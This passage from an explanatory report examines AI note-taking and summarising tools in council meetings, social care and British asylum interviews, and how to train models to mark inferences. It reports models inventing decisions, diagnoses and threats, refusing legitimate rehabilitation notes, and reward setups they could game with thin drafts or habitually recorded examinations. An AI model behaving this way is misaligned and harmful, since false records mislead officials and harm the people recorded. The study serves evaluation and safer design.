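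The search produced 1,049 failures. The largest group, at 27.3%, consisted of confident readings of vague wording, such as an unclear "this". In 13.4% the assistant presented a tentative discussion as a decision, and in 10.4% it invented an action or added an owner or deadline that nobody had assigned. Another 16.0% credited the wrong speaker. The percentages published for each assistant give these counts:

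| Failure | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated decision | 15 | 61 | 65 |
| Invented or over-specified action | 28 | 29 | 52 |
| Wrong speaker | 19 | 47 | 102 |
| All failures | 177 | 349 | 523 |

Khairy and colleagues call invented actions the distinctive failure of GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models. Invented actions make up a larger share of its errors than of GPT-4.1's, but the number is almost the same for both. GPT-5.2-chat overstated far fewer decisions and confused fewer speakers, but it was no better at leaving actions unassigned. Each model faced its own set of questions, so small differences between the counts mean little.

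The search looked for difficult questions, so GPT-5.2-chat's 5.2% failure rate isn't its error rate in ordinary use. In a test on five transcripts, the search found failures about 2.5 times as often as one that chose the type of question at random. The scoring is also imperfect. When Khairy and colleagues checked it against ratings by another company's model, about 15% of the answers flagged as failures were not rated as failures. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any of the three.

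GPT-5.2-chat failed about half as often on parliamentary sessions (3.4%) as on product design meetings (7.0%). This fits the idea that formal procedure leaves less to infer, though the two kinds of meeting differ in many other ways. Its parliamentary failures were more often severe.

The experiment tested answers to questions, not minutes. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to minutes by measuring whether software assigns each action to the right person. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which makes meeting software. They had a language model invent organisations, with staff, projects, emails and meetings, and turned the meeting scripts into audio. They then tested two systems on 238 of the meetings.

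| Information available | OpenAI system | Gemini system |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of one meeting | 0.485 | 0.069 |
| Audio and the system's own notes on earlier meetings | 0.504 | 0.071 |
| All of that, plus names, voice samples, slides and emails | 0.690 | 0.630 |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the OpenAI system got partial credit for a near match and the Gemini system had to give the exact name. Many of the errors were probably in getting names right rather than in working out who was responsible. In one example, the OpenAI system assigned an action to "Bevan". It changed this to "Devin" when it had its earlier notes, and to the right person, Devon Ashby, only when it had the full information. Asking a user to type in the speakers' names, as Minute's demonstration version does, should prevent many such mistakes. But even with all the information, both systems lost about a third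 of the available credit.

Porada and colleagues could score the systems exactly, because the invented organisations came with a list of the true actions. Real meetings have no such list, and sometimes the correct answer is that nobody took the job. A system could score well on this measure and still wrongly record Priya's phone call as a project.

Other evaluations can miss invented decisions. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a competition in which software wrote minutes. The organisers lacked the money for human evaluation, so they relied mainly on GPT-4 to score the minutes for adequacy, fluency, grammar and relevance. Minutes that turn a suggestion into a decision can still be fluent, grammatical and relevant. The human annotators in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) instead checked individual facts against the transcript, following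 the rule "Proposals are not decisions". They marked a decision as unsupported if the participants had only proposed it.

### What a secretary can do

Human secretaries infer too. A Macmillan textbook tells minute-takers to leave out an argument in which someone calls a colleague's idea stupid and describe the outcome instead. Its example minutes say that after a discussion of the two approaches, the chair asked a committee to consider them and report back. Someone had to decide that this was the outcome. If secretaries wrote down only explicit decisions, the minutes of most informal meetings would look as if nothing had happened, and staff would still have to guess what to do next.

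But a secretary is in the room, so she sees who nods and who frowns, and she may know that this chair says "fine" before every vote. The same textbook advises her to interrupt if necessary and ask for clarification. She can ask "Is that a decision?" in two seconds, and everyone hears the answer. A system that receives the recording afterwards has none of these advantages.

The software could send its questions after the meeting, as some AI scribes do with doctors. This works less well for minutes because a doctor knows what diagnosis she had in mind, while a chair doesn't know whether five silent people agreed with her. She may sincerely answer yes because she took their silence as consent. The software should ask her only what she meant by "that" and whether she intended to settle the matter. Priya can confirm her own action, but the members have to confirm their agreement themselves. It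 would be simpler to show the proposed decision on a screen before the group moves to the next item.

### Approval at the next meeting

Approval seems a stronger check than one person's signature because everyone who attended can read the minutes and object, but members are unlikely to catch errors independently of one another. If each of five members had an independent 30% chance of noticing a false decision and speaking up, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 83%. The real chance is probably lower, because members who skimmed the draft may each assume that someone else read it properly, and nobody may want to reopen the question if the chair seems satisfied.

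Approving the minutes also relies on silence. Under Robert's Rules, the chair asks for corrections, and if nobody offers one, the minutes stand approved. If the software wrongly recorded silence as consent at the first meeting, the mistake can become official if nobody corrects it at the second. Members who missed the first meeting may also take part in the approval, though they can't know firsthand what happened.

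Approval can also come too late. The officer may have given notice on the shop weeks before the group sees the minutes, and outsiders may already have read an AI summary. Open Council Network, which publishes such summaries, reminds readers that a council may discuss an earlier decision without taking a new one. By the next meeting, some members will remember the draft they have just read more clearly than the discussion.

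Many of the meetings in the Minute pilot probably had no such approval. Councils used Minute for supervisions, one-to-ones and training sessions, where the person who ran the meeting may be the only one who checks the notes. Her review is then much like a doctor's review of a clinical note, except that she is also vouching for what other people agreed to.

Neither *Evaluation-as-Search* nor *OSynth* tested whether members catch errors when they approve minutes. They would probably catch more if they received the draft within a day or two, with inferred decisions and actions in a separate list, and if each person named in an action had to accept it. The group should keep the recording until it has approved the minutes, so that Priya can check what she agreed to. Lawyers may prefer to delete it sooner. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) warns companies that they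 may have to disclose AI transcripts and summaries in litigation.

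## Social work notes and asylum summaries

A child doesn't approve a social worker's notes of a visit, and asylum applicants in Britain never see the AI summaries of their interviews. Officials use such records to decide what care people get or whether they can stay in the country. Members of a council working group, by contrast, can read its minutes and object to them.

### What social workers reported

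The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, found 85 British local authorities using AI scribes in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February 2026 the institute published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools. The other interviewees included council managers and outside experts. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, the study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025.

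Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, presented the findings in a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. A few could work close to normal office hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. One used the time she saved to message children and ask how school had gone.

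Even the enthusiasts had seen errors. In one case, the draft said a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), although the conversation hadn't covered suicide. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before the record reached the council's system. If she had missed it, colleagues might have treated the person as a suicide risk for years. Bruff doesn't say whether the software made the passage up or read too much into a remark like "I can't go on like this".

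Other drafts named the wrong people, or described the weather and someone's pets when the social worker needed a record of how a child's parents were fighting. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Interviews can't give an error rate, because social workers can describe only the errors they noticed, and nobody compared a sample of drafts with their recordings. None of the social workers thought errors remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. They may all have been sincere, since they could have missed errors in their own records. Bruff said that the frequency of errors is unknown because councils mostly evaluate how much time the tools save.

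The interviewees also disagreed about what checking a draft involves. Some skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line, which could take up to an hour according to CASCAIDr, and some of them saved no time. If a council measures only the time saved, the people who check least will therefore score best.

### What carers considered fair

In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) tested how much checking matters to the public. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed 1,102 responses. All the carers read about Alex, a person with mobility problems who becomes tearful while a social worker assesses their needs at home. The researchers randomly assigned each carer one of three endings, in which the social worker typed notes during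 the visit, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used an AI summary without checking it.

The carers then rated nine aspects of fairness. The table shows net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for five of them.

| The process… | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
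| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| treated Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

The carers' average ratings for typed notes and checked AI summaries did not differ significantly on six of the nine measures. Typed notes did better on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only the information needed. Jed Meers said in the CELCIS webinar that the checked summary's higher scores for information and transparency were also significant, but the tests in the published article found no significant difference on either.

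The carers who accepted the checked summary were given a version of the story in which the social worker made sure that it "accurately reflected what was discussed". Some of the institute's interviewees checked their summaries much less thoroughly, and a real person in Alex's position would have no way of knowing.

The experiment has other limits. Only 10% of the carers had been through a needs assessment themselves, although about half cared for someone who had. None of them read about a summary that contained something Alex hadn't said, so the ratings don't show whether people would accept a sound inference.

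Their written comments are more useful on that point. Some carers doubted that software could pick up tone or distress, which matters because Alex cries in the story. One asked what would happen if a confused or upset person gave an answer they hadn't thought through. Several wanted the person being assessed to see and correct the summary, and one wrote that "this should be done automatically."

### The same notes for a man and a woman

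In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that low-level gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain error. A careful social worker can find a false sentence about suicide, but she is much less likely to notice that a draft would have been worded differently if her client had been a man.

Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) looked for such differences in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. They took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Language models summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*. Any consistent difference within the pairs had to come from the model, because only the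 gender had changed in the records.

LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men. Its summary for an 84-year-old man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while its summary for a woman with the same notes described her as "independent" despite her limitations. Councils rely partly on such descriptions to decide how much care to provide, so the woman could have received less help.

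Both summaries might pass a check against the notes. A woman can be independent in some ways and have poor mobility, and every summary leaves something out. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares the two versions, and a social worker sees only one.

The four models tested are old. Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 came out in 2024, and BART and T5 in 2019. Google pointed out in 2025 that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models that councils use now. They show that the problem isn't inevitable, because Llama 3 had no gender differences on any measure, as eWeek's *Study* notes. A council or supplier could repeat the test on a current model and also swap other details, such as a person's nationality.

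### How the Home Office tested its asylum summaries

Transcripts of British asylum interviews can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise them for the officials who decide claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first phase, 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

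The officials with summaries reviewed each transcript 23 minutes faster on average, or 32%. That implies about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 with it. The officials reported these figures themselves, and the Home Office cautions that such data may be inaccurate.

Technical specialists checked each summary before any official saw it. They withdrew 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without one. The Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. It concluded that the tool neither improved nor harmed decisions.

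The pilot could support that conclusion only for summaries that specialists had already approved. If the 9% had reached the officials, some decisions might have been worse.

Some officials had doubts even about the approved summaries. The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in them, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this was about six people. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said this reduced the time they saved, presumably because they had to search for each passage themselves.

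The evaluation doesn't give separate figures for inaccurate and incomplete summaries, or distinguish inferences from inventions. A summary that supplied a plausible date might have been among the 9%, or the specialists might have accepted it.

### The summaries since April 2026

The Home Office rolled the tool out to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that applicants can't see or correct the summaries and that the Home Office refuses to publish the prompt. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell what the model is told about inferring facts, such as whether it must leave out a date the applicant didn't give. Sara Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended.

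Home Office specialists have since checked 203 summaries from live cases. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%, Illingworth reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* stresses that this failure rate is higher than the pilot's error rate.

The two rates measure different things, however. In the pilot, specialists could withdraw a summary because information was missing. The form for live cases has five criteria, and a summary fails only if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score can't make it fail. The 22% may therefore exclude some omissions that the pilot would have counted.

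Consistency is the criterion most likely to catch an invented date or motive, but the Home Office hasn't published the form or said how many of the 45 failed on consistency. Even this check doesn't show how often the summaries contain things applicants didn't say.

The Open Rights Group says the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many were generated, so Illingworth assumes one for each of roughly 70,000 cases and reaches a similar figure. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary first. Now an official who receives a faulty one will usually have to find the fault alone.

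In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister answers for the government that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes are reading time, so officials save them only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. That may be too strong, because someone who knows the outline of a claim can read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that told them what the claim was about. The pilot didn't measure how much of each transcript they read.

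Officials also work under pressure. John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that asylum units had missed their quality targets for over two years and that managers concentrated on productivity. His evidence predates the rollout, so this isn't a finding about the tool, but it describes the conditions in which officials are supposed to notice the tool's mistakes.

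Tuckett's inspectorate may now look at the tool itself. In October 2026 it asked the Open Rights Group for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy, and that it had already promised to publish updated evaluations.

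### "After the harvest"

Suppose an official asks an applicant, through an interpreter, when and why he left his village. He answers:

> The men came to my brother's shop a second time. My mother said I should go. I left after the harvest.

A model might summarise this as:

> The applicant fled in October 2024 because he feared the men who had threatened his brother.

It reads well, and every part is plausible. But the applicant didn't give a month, mention a threat or say that he was afraid. Some weeks later he sends in a written statement with more detail.

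| In the summary | In the interview | In the later statement |
|---|---|---|
| He left in October 2024 | He left "after the harvest" | He left in December, when the olives were in |
| The men had threatened his brother | The men came to the shop a second time | They asked his brother where the applicant was |
| He left because he feared them | His mother said he should go | He wanted to stay, but his mother insisted |

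The statement is fully consistent with the interview, but an official who compares it with the summary will find a date that differs by two months, no mention of the threat and a different reason for leaving. The applicant told the truth both times, yet these differences would make him look unreliable. Many applicants have no documents to prove what happened to them, so the decision can depend on whether the official believes them, and a changing story is a common reason for disbelief.

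The invented threat could also change the legal claim. To qualify as a refugee, a person must fear persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. Men who ask a shopkeeper where his brother is may be looking for the brother because of something he believes or did. An official who reads only that they threatened the shopkeeper might assume they wanted money and never ask about the brother.

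The official can find all this in the transcript, but first she has to doubt the summary. If the summary has no references, she also has to find three short sentences in 50 pages. And if she read the summary first, she may take "My mother said I should go" as confirmation that the family was afraid.

A safer summary is only slightly longer:

> He left "after the harvest" (no date given). Before that, "the men" came to his brother's shop a second time. He did not say what they wanted. His mother said he should go. Answers 41 to 43 cover this.

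An official can now see that the date and the men's purpose are missing. She could ask the applicant about them instead of treating his later answers as a contradiction.

Quoting an asylum interview has limits when the English words are the interpreter's. A word the interpreter translated as "harvest" may be the name of a season. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds further risks of error. Quoting the transcript at least avoids adding the AI's interpretation to the interpreter's.

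### When the subject pays for the mistake

The software can prompt a doctor for a missing diagnosis, or a police officer to say whether she used radar, because each knows the answer. Prompting the official who signs an asylum summary works less well, because only the applicant knows why he left. The official may not even have conducted the interview. The Home Office says the tool helps with "(re)familiarisation", which suggests that some officials are returning to a case and others are new to it.

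A mistake also harms the signer less than the subject. In the earlier calculation, a true inferred statement was worth 1 and a false one −19, so the software needed to be more than 95% sure before writing it unmarked. Suppose a false statement takes only a minute or two of the signer's time, which we can count as −1. If a council or ministry sets the rule for the signer's convenience, the threshold falls to 50%. An inference that is 80% likely to be right then seems worth including, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If we count the harm of 19 to the subject instead, the same inference is worth 0.8 − 3.8 = −3.

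Social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. But that can happen only if someone discovers the error, and the person most able to recognise it may never see the record.

Illingworth points out that asylum applicants are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the summary of it. The Home Office also doesn't tell them that it uses AI on their case. A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that the use of the tools was probably unlawful. One of its concerns was that the Home Office may be breaching data protection law if applicants can't correct inaccurate summaries. In a passage quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service, the opinion stresses that the tools "create new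 text" instead of just indexing existing text. No court has decided whether using them is lawful.

The Home Office could send applicants the summary along with the interview record. Someone would have to translate it and wait for a reply, which could easily take longer than the 23 minutes the tool saves. Adding references to the transcript would take much less time. They wouldn't help an applicant who never sees the summary, but an official could use them to check a date in seconds.

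In social care, an error in the notes may not be corrected for decades. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said in the CELCIS webinar that a person's file is "a record of their life", which some people ask to read as adults. He believes AI scribes have made these files more detailed. But by the time someone finds a false passage, the social worker may have left and the council may have deleted the recording. Many people could correct their notes much sooner if social workers showed them a draft soon after the visit. There would have to be exceptions, for example when the notes record a suspicion that a relative in the same house is abusing a child.

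Morgan also asks managers to check that records are personal to each family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". He is right to want notes that aren't formulaic, but the check could also remove a reader's only hint that software wrote the text. Bruff, by contrast, wants courts and other decision-makers to be able to identify AI-written records more easily. A council can keep the notes personal and also state in the file that AI drafted them.

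### Labelling the professional's judgement

Social workers can fairly object that their notes were never meant to contain only what people said. Meers and colleagues describe writing as part of how social workers form a professional judgement. If a child goes quiet whenever her stepfather comes into the room, the social worker should write it down. Limiting the whole record to what people said would exclude some of the social worker's most important observations.

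Leaving out an inference can also be dangerous. If Alex says "I can't see the point any more", a social worker shouldn't wait for the word "suicide" before considering the risk. But she should record the concern as her own:

> Alex said, "I can't see the point any more." I did not ask about suicidal thoughts. Alex was tearful and avoided looking at me. I assessed Alex's mood as low and the risk of self-harm as unclear. I will phone tomorrow and ask.

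A colleague who reads this can tell what Alex said, what the social worker saw and what she concluded. Alex could accept the quotation and still dispute the assessment. Writing "Alex reported suicidal ideation" instead would attribute the social worker's worry to Alex.

Software can draft the first sentence from the recording, and it can check the second, since the transcript shows whether she asked. It can't see Alex avoiding her eyes. It could produce a plausible assessment, but the heading "My assessment" would be false unless she had reached that conclusion herself. A social worker who skims drafts for two minutes could easily adopt the software's guess as her professional opinion. The safer design leaves a placeholder for the assessment, which she fills in or dictates. Completing it takes up some of the time she saved, but the risk assessment is the part of the record that most needs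 her training.

The same rule would help with the gender differences in the LSE study. "Independent" is a judgement about how well someone copes, while "she walks to the shop with a frame" is a checkable fact. If the software could write only facts and left judgements to the social worker, it would have fewer opportunities to describe a woman's needs in milder terms. It could still choose different facts for men and women, so councils would need to keep running paired tests.

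Asylum officials make judgements too, but they don't need to put them in a summary of the interview. An official who doubts the applicant's account of the harvest can explain why in the decision, where the applicant can read the reasons and challenge them on appeal.

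## Training and testing a model to follow a chosen inference rule

A clinic, council or ministry that has chosen an inference rule still has to get a language model to follow it. The model's developer has already given it general rules that affect how it fills gaps.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules settle

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. Care includes following professional norms and doing work people can rely on.

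In its new Model Spec, OpenAI warns against reading requests too literally or too liberally. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. A model may consider what a user would decide on reflection, but shouldn't treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. By the same principle, a scribe shouldn't record a diagnosis the doctor would probably make as one she has made.

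Other parts of the Spec fit records less well. Mowshowitz summarises the new advice on context as telling the model to work in what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible. This helps when a chatbot suggests recipes to a vegetarian, but a scribe that silently adds an inferred diagnosis leaves an unmarked inference in the record. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), told models to make a safe guess where they could when a request was unclear, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". In a chat, the model can state its assumption in a separate sentence, but a record needs the assumption marked in the text that the signer approves.

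OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August change that clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. The request "Summarise the foot examination" has such a premise if the recording contains no foot examination.

According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec let models transform some sensitive content supplied by a user, including personal data, that they otherwise had to restrict. This would let a model summarise a psychiatric record, but the rule is about harmful content and doesn't settle whether the summary may add a diagnosis.

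*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, including interpreting instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty as including appropriate uncertainty and avoiding false impressions. An unmarked guess about a foot examination hides uncertainty, but leaving the patient's main diagnosis out of a note can create a false impression, so honesty alone isn't enough to choose between a full draft and a thin one.

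It is also unclear whose honesty is at stake when a model writes as someone else. Anthropic's honesty rules exempt "performative assertions", and Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives the examples of arguing as devil's advocate and playing a character. A draft that says "I examined her feet" is in the doctor's voice, but later readers will take it as fact. The scribe's developers should therefore state that the exemption doesn't apply to records.

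Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but warns that they work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Predictability matters more in records than in most texts because readers usually can't ask the model what it meant. Under OpenAI's Spec, developers direct an application within limits set by OpenAI, and users can direct the model only as far as the developer allows. A clinic's inference rule therefore belongs in the developer's instructions, where an individual doctor can't switch it off.

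### From a rule to a specification

A specification for clinical notes could state what evidence each kind of statement needs and how it should be marked. A rule like "Infer only what is safe" is too vague for a model to follow or a tester to check.

| Kind of statement | When the draft may state it | What the draft shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in other words | Someone said it | The fact, with any hedge the speaker used |
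| Diagnosis nobody named | Two separate signs point to it | "[Inferred: type 2 diabetes, from metformin and morning sugars. Confirm or delete.]" |
| Dose or measurement | Someone said the number | The number, or "[Dose not stated]" |
| Examination, test or advice | Words in this consultation show that it happened | The act, or "[Feet: examined? Findings?]" |
| Consent to recording | Never | "[Consent: signer to complete]" |

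The model may never infer doses, acts or consent under this rule. Even a likely dose can be the wrong one for this patient.

Requiring two signs for a diagnosis is a judgement, and a cautious clinic might require more. In Australia, a scribe that writes diagnoses no one named would probably count as a medical device even with the marks, so a supplier there might have it write an open question instead.

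The specification also needs an order of priority, or its instructions may conflict, as Included Health's did over unstated diagnoses. One line can prevent this: "If a heading asks for something these rules forbid, leave a placeholder."

### Prompts and example drafts

The simplest way to give a model the specification is a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that accompany every transcript. For the rules above it could include:

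> If nobody named a diagnosis, write one only if the conversation contains two separate signs of it. Mark it as inferred and name the signs. Never infer a dose, an examination or consent.

Developers often add a few example transcripts with good drafts to show the model what a mark looks like in place. But models can copy more from examples than developers intended. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, compared a prompt containing two primary care examples with their own prompt, which had none. They measured the share of medical concepts in clinicians' notes that also appeared in the drafts. With the model Qwen3-235B, the prompt with examples did better on simulated general medicine consultations (68.1% against 60.4%) but worse on real rehabilitation sessions (34.9% against 45.7%). Before the researchers added a paragraph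 about rehabilitation that forbade refusals, the model had refused to write notes for 28 of the 45 sessions, classifying them as invalid clinical encounters.

The two prompts also differed in layout and citations, so the examples may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, a clinic should take its examples from its own kind of consultation. At least one example should have a placeholder where a guess would be tempting, because a model shown only successful inferences may learn to make an inference every time.

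### Preference pairs and what clinicians write

A developer who can train the model can also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of drafts of the same transcript, with one labelled as better. To teach an inference rule, the developer should use pairs that differ only in the statement the rule applies to. Otherwise the model could learn to write longer or shorter drafts instead.

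The easiest source of pairs is a scribe already in use, with the AI draft as the worse version and the signed note as the better one. But clinicians' edits are unreliable because they include billing details, personal style and things the microphone missed. Hossain and colleagues used the 45 rehabilitation sessions to measure how much a recording can miss. They split the therapists' notes into 862 claims and had five language models vote on whether the transcript supported each one. The majority found no support for 475 claims (55%). Many of these were about things therapists see or measure, such as how a patient walks and how much help they need.

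A model that learns to reproduce these claims learns to describe how someone walks without having seen them walk. Some models may already do this. Before any revision, Qwen3-235B's drafts contained 17.3% of the claims that a majority of the five models considered unsupported, and 7.6% of those that all five did. Some of these matches may be labelling errors, but where the model guessed correctly, training on the therapists' notes would reward the guess.

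Published reference notes have similar faults. For their August 2026 paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Many of the discrepancies were omissions, which a clinician may make for good reason. Others removed the clinician's doubt. When a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", the note recorded a definite diagnosis, and a model trained on that note would learn to drop "I think".

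The edits are still useful if someone first compares each one with the source:

- If a doctor restores a symptom that the patient mentioned, the signed version is a good target.
- If she adds an examination finding that nobody said aloud, the target should be a placeholder for the finding, because that is the best the software could have done.
- If she deletes something accurate, the pair may show only her taste.
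- If she changes nothing, the draft may still contain errors she missed.

### Rewards that favour thin drafts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several drafts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in this way. GPT-4o first listed the individual claims in each conversation. Llama wrote three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o split each note into claims too. The grader then calculated two quantities:

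- **Precision (P):** the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports.
- **Recall (R):** the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains.

The reward was 10 × 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when P and R are both high. Training made the model more likely to write a note if the note's reward was above the average for its group of three, and less likely if the reward was below that average.

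| Test conversations | Version of the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | Before training | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| Same collection as the training data | After training | 89.9% | 69.2% |
| ACI-Bench, a different collection | Before training | 88.6% | 65.2% |
| ACI-Bench, a different collection | After training | 90.8% | 69.7% |

After training, the model made fewer unsupported claims and left less out. On the first set, the share of claims missing from the notes fell from 35.4% to 30.8%. Training and testing used the same scoring method, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well with GPT-4o. When Jhaveri and colleagues had GPT-5 compare notes from before and after training, it chose the post-training notes more often for completeness and brevity, but was about evenly split on factual accuracy.

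The reward has to include recall because the easiest way to avoid unsupported statements is to write less. Suppose a conversation contains 20 facts and the model writes three drafts.

| Draft | Statements | Supported | Precision | Recall | Combined score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18 | 17 | 94% | 85% | 0.89 |
| Medium | 12 | 11 | 92% | 55% | 0.69 |
| Thin | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |

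If the reward depends only on precision, the thin draft is the only one above the group's average of 95%, so training makes thin drafts more likely. With the combined score, the average is 0.66, and training makes full drafts more likely. In a variant that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, any note with a combined score below 0.6 got no reward. This variant performed about as well after two rounds of training as the standard version did after three.

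Training on the combined score still doesn't teach a model to follow a chosen inference rule. If nobody says "diabetes", the diagnosis may be missing from the list of claims from the conversation, in which case including it can't improve recall. It may also lower precision if the grader decides that the conversation doesn't support it. Marking the diagnosis as an inference doesn't change either score. This reward therefore pushes a model towards strict fidelity, even if the clinic wants inferences included and marked.

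A graded reward for the specification could reuse the figures from the earlier cost calculation. Recording a stated fact would earn 1 point, and a warranted inference marked as such would earn 0.9. An unwarranted inference would lose 3 points if marked and 19 if not, and an invented dose or act would lose 19 either way. A warranted but unmarked inference should earn nothing, or the model will learn to omit the marks.

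The grader should check the acts recorded in a note against the transcript, even if the developer has video of the consultation. Suppose doctors examine the feet at 97 of every 100 diabetes reviews, and the model gains 1 point for a correct entry and loses 19 for a wrong one. If the reward depends on what happened in the room, writing "feet examined" in every note earns an average of 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40 points, so the model will learn to do it.

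Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that developers could also weight the reward toward goals such as complete billing. That is risky without a separate penalty for recording acts that did not happen, because an invented examination can make a bill look more complete.

### Judges that overlook omissions

A reward that includes recall depends on a grader that notices missing facts, and language models are bad at noticing them when asked directly. Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on 293 notes from which they had removed one fact and 202 in which they had added or altered one. They compared each faulty note's score with that of its correct version. A judge that scores the faulty note lower in only half of the pairs does no better than chance.

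Eight simple judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of those with omissions, counting ties as half. In practice, a judge has no correct version to compare a note with. The best of the eight by this measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to omissions leaving no text for the judge to point to.

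They then tried changing the instructions. A judge their company uses has the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its prompt, so they tested three versions of it.

| Instruction | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original line | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions added | 25.6% | 12.1% |

The explicit instruction helped, though deleting the exclusion did not, and the judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions and flagged one in eight complete notes. Another judge, which answered only yes or no, flagged far more notes, with or without omissions, when told to check completeness as well as accuracy. The share of notes with omissions that it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, and its false alarm rate rose from 8.9% to 31.8%.

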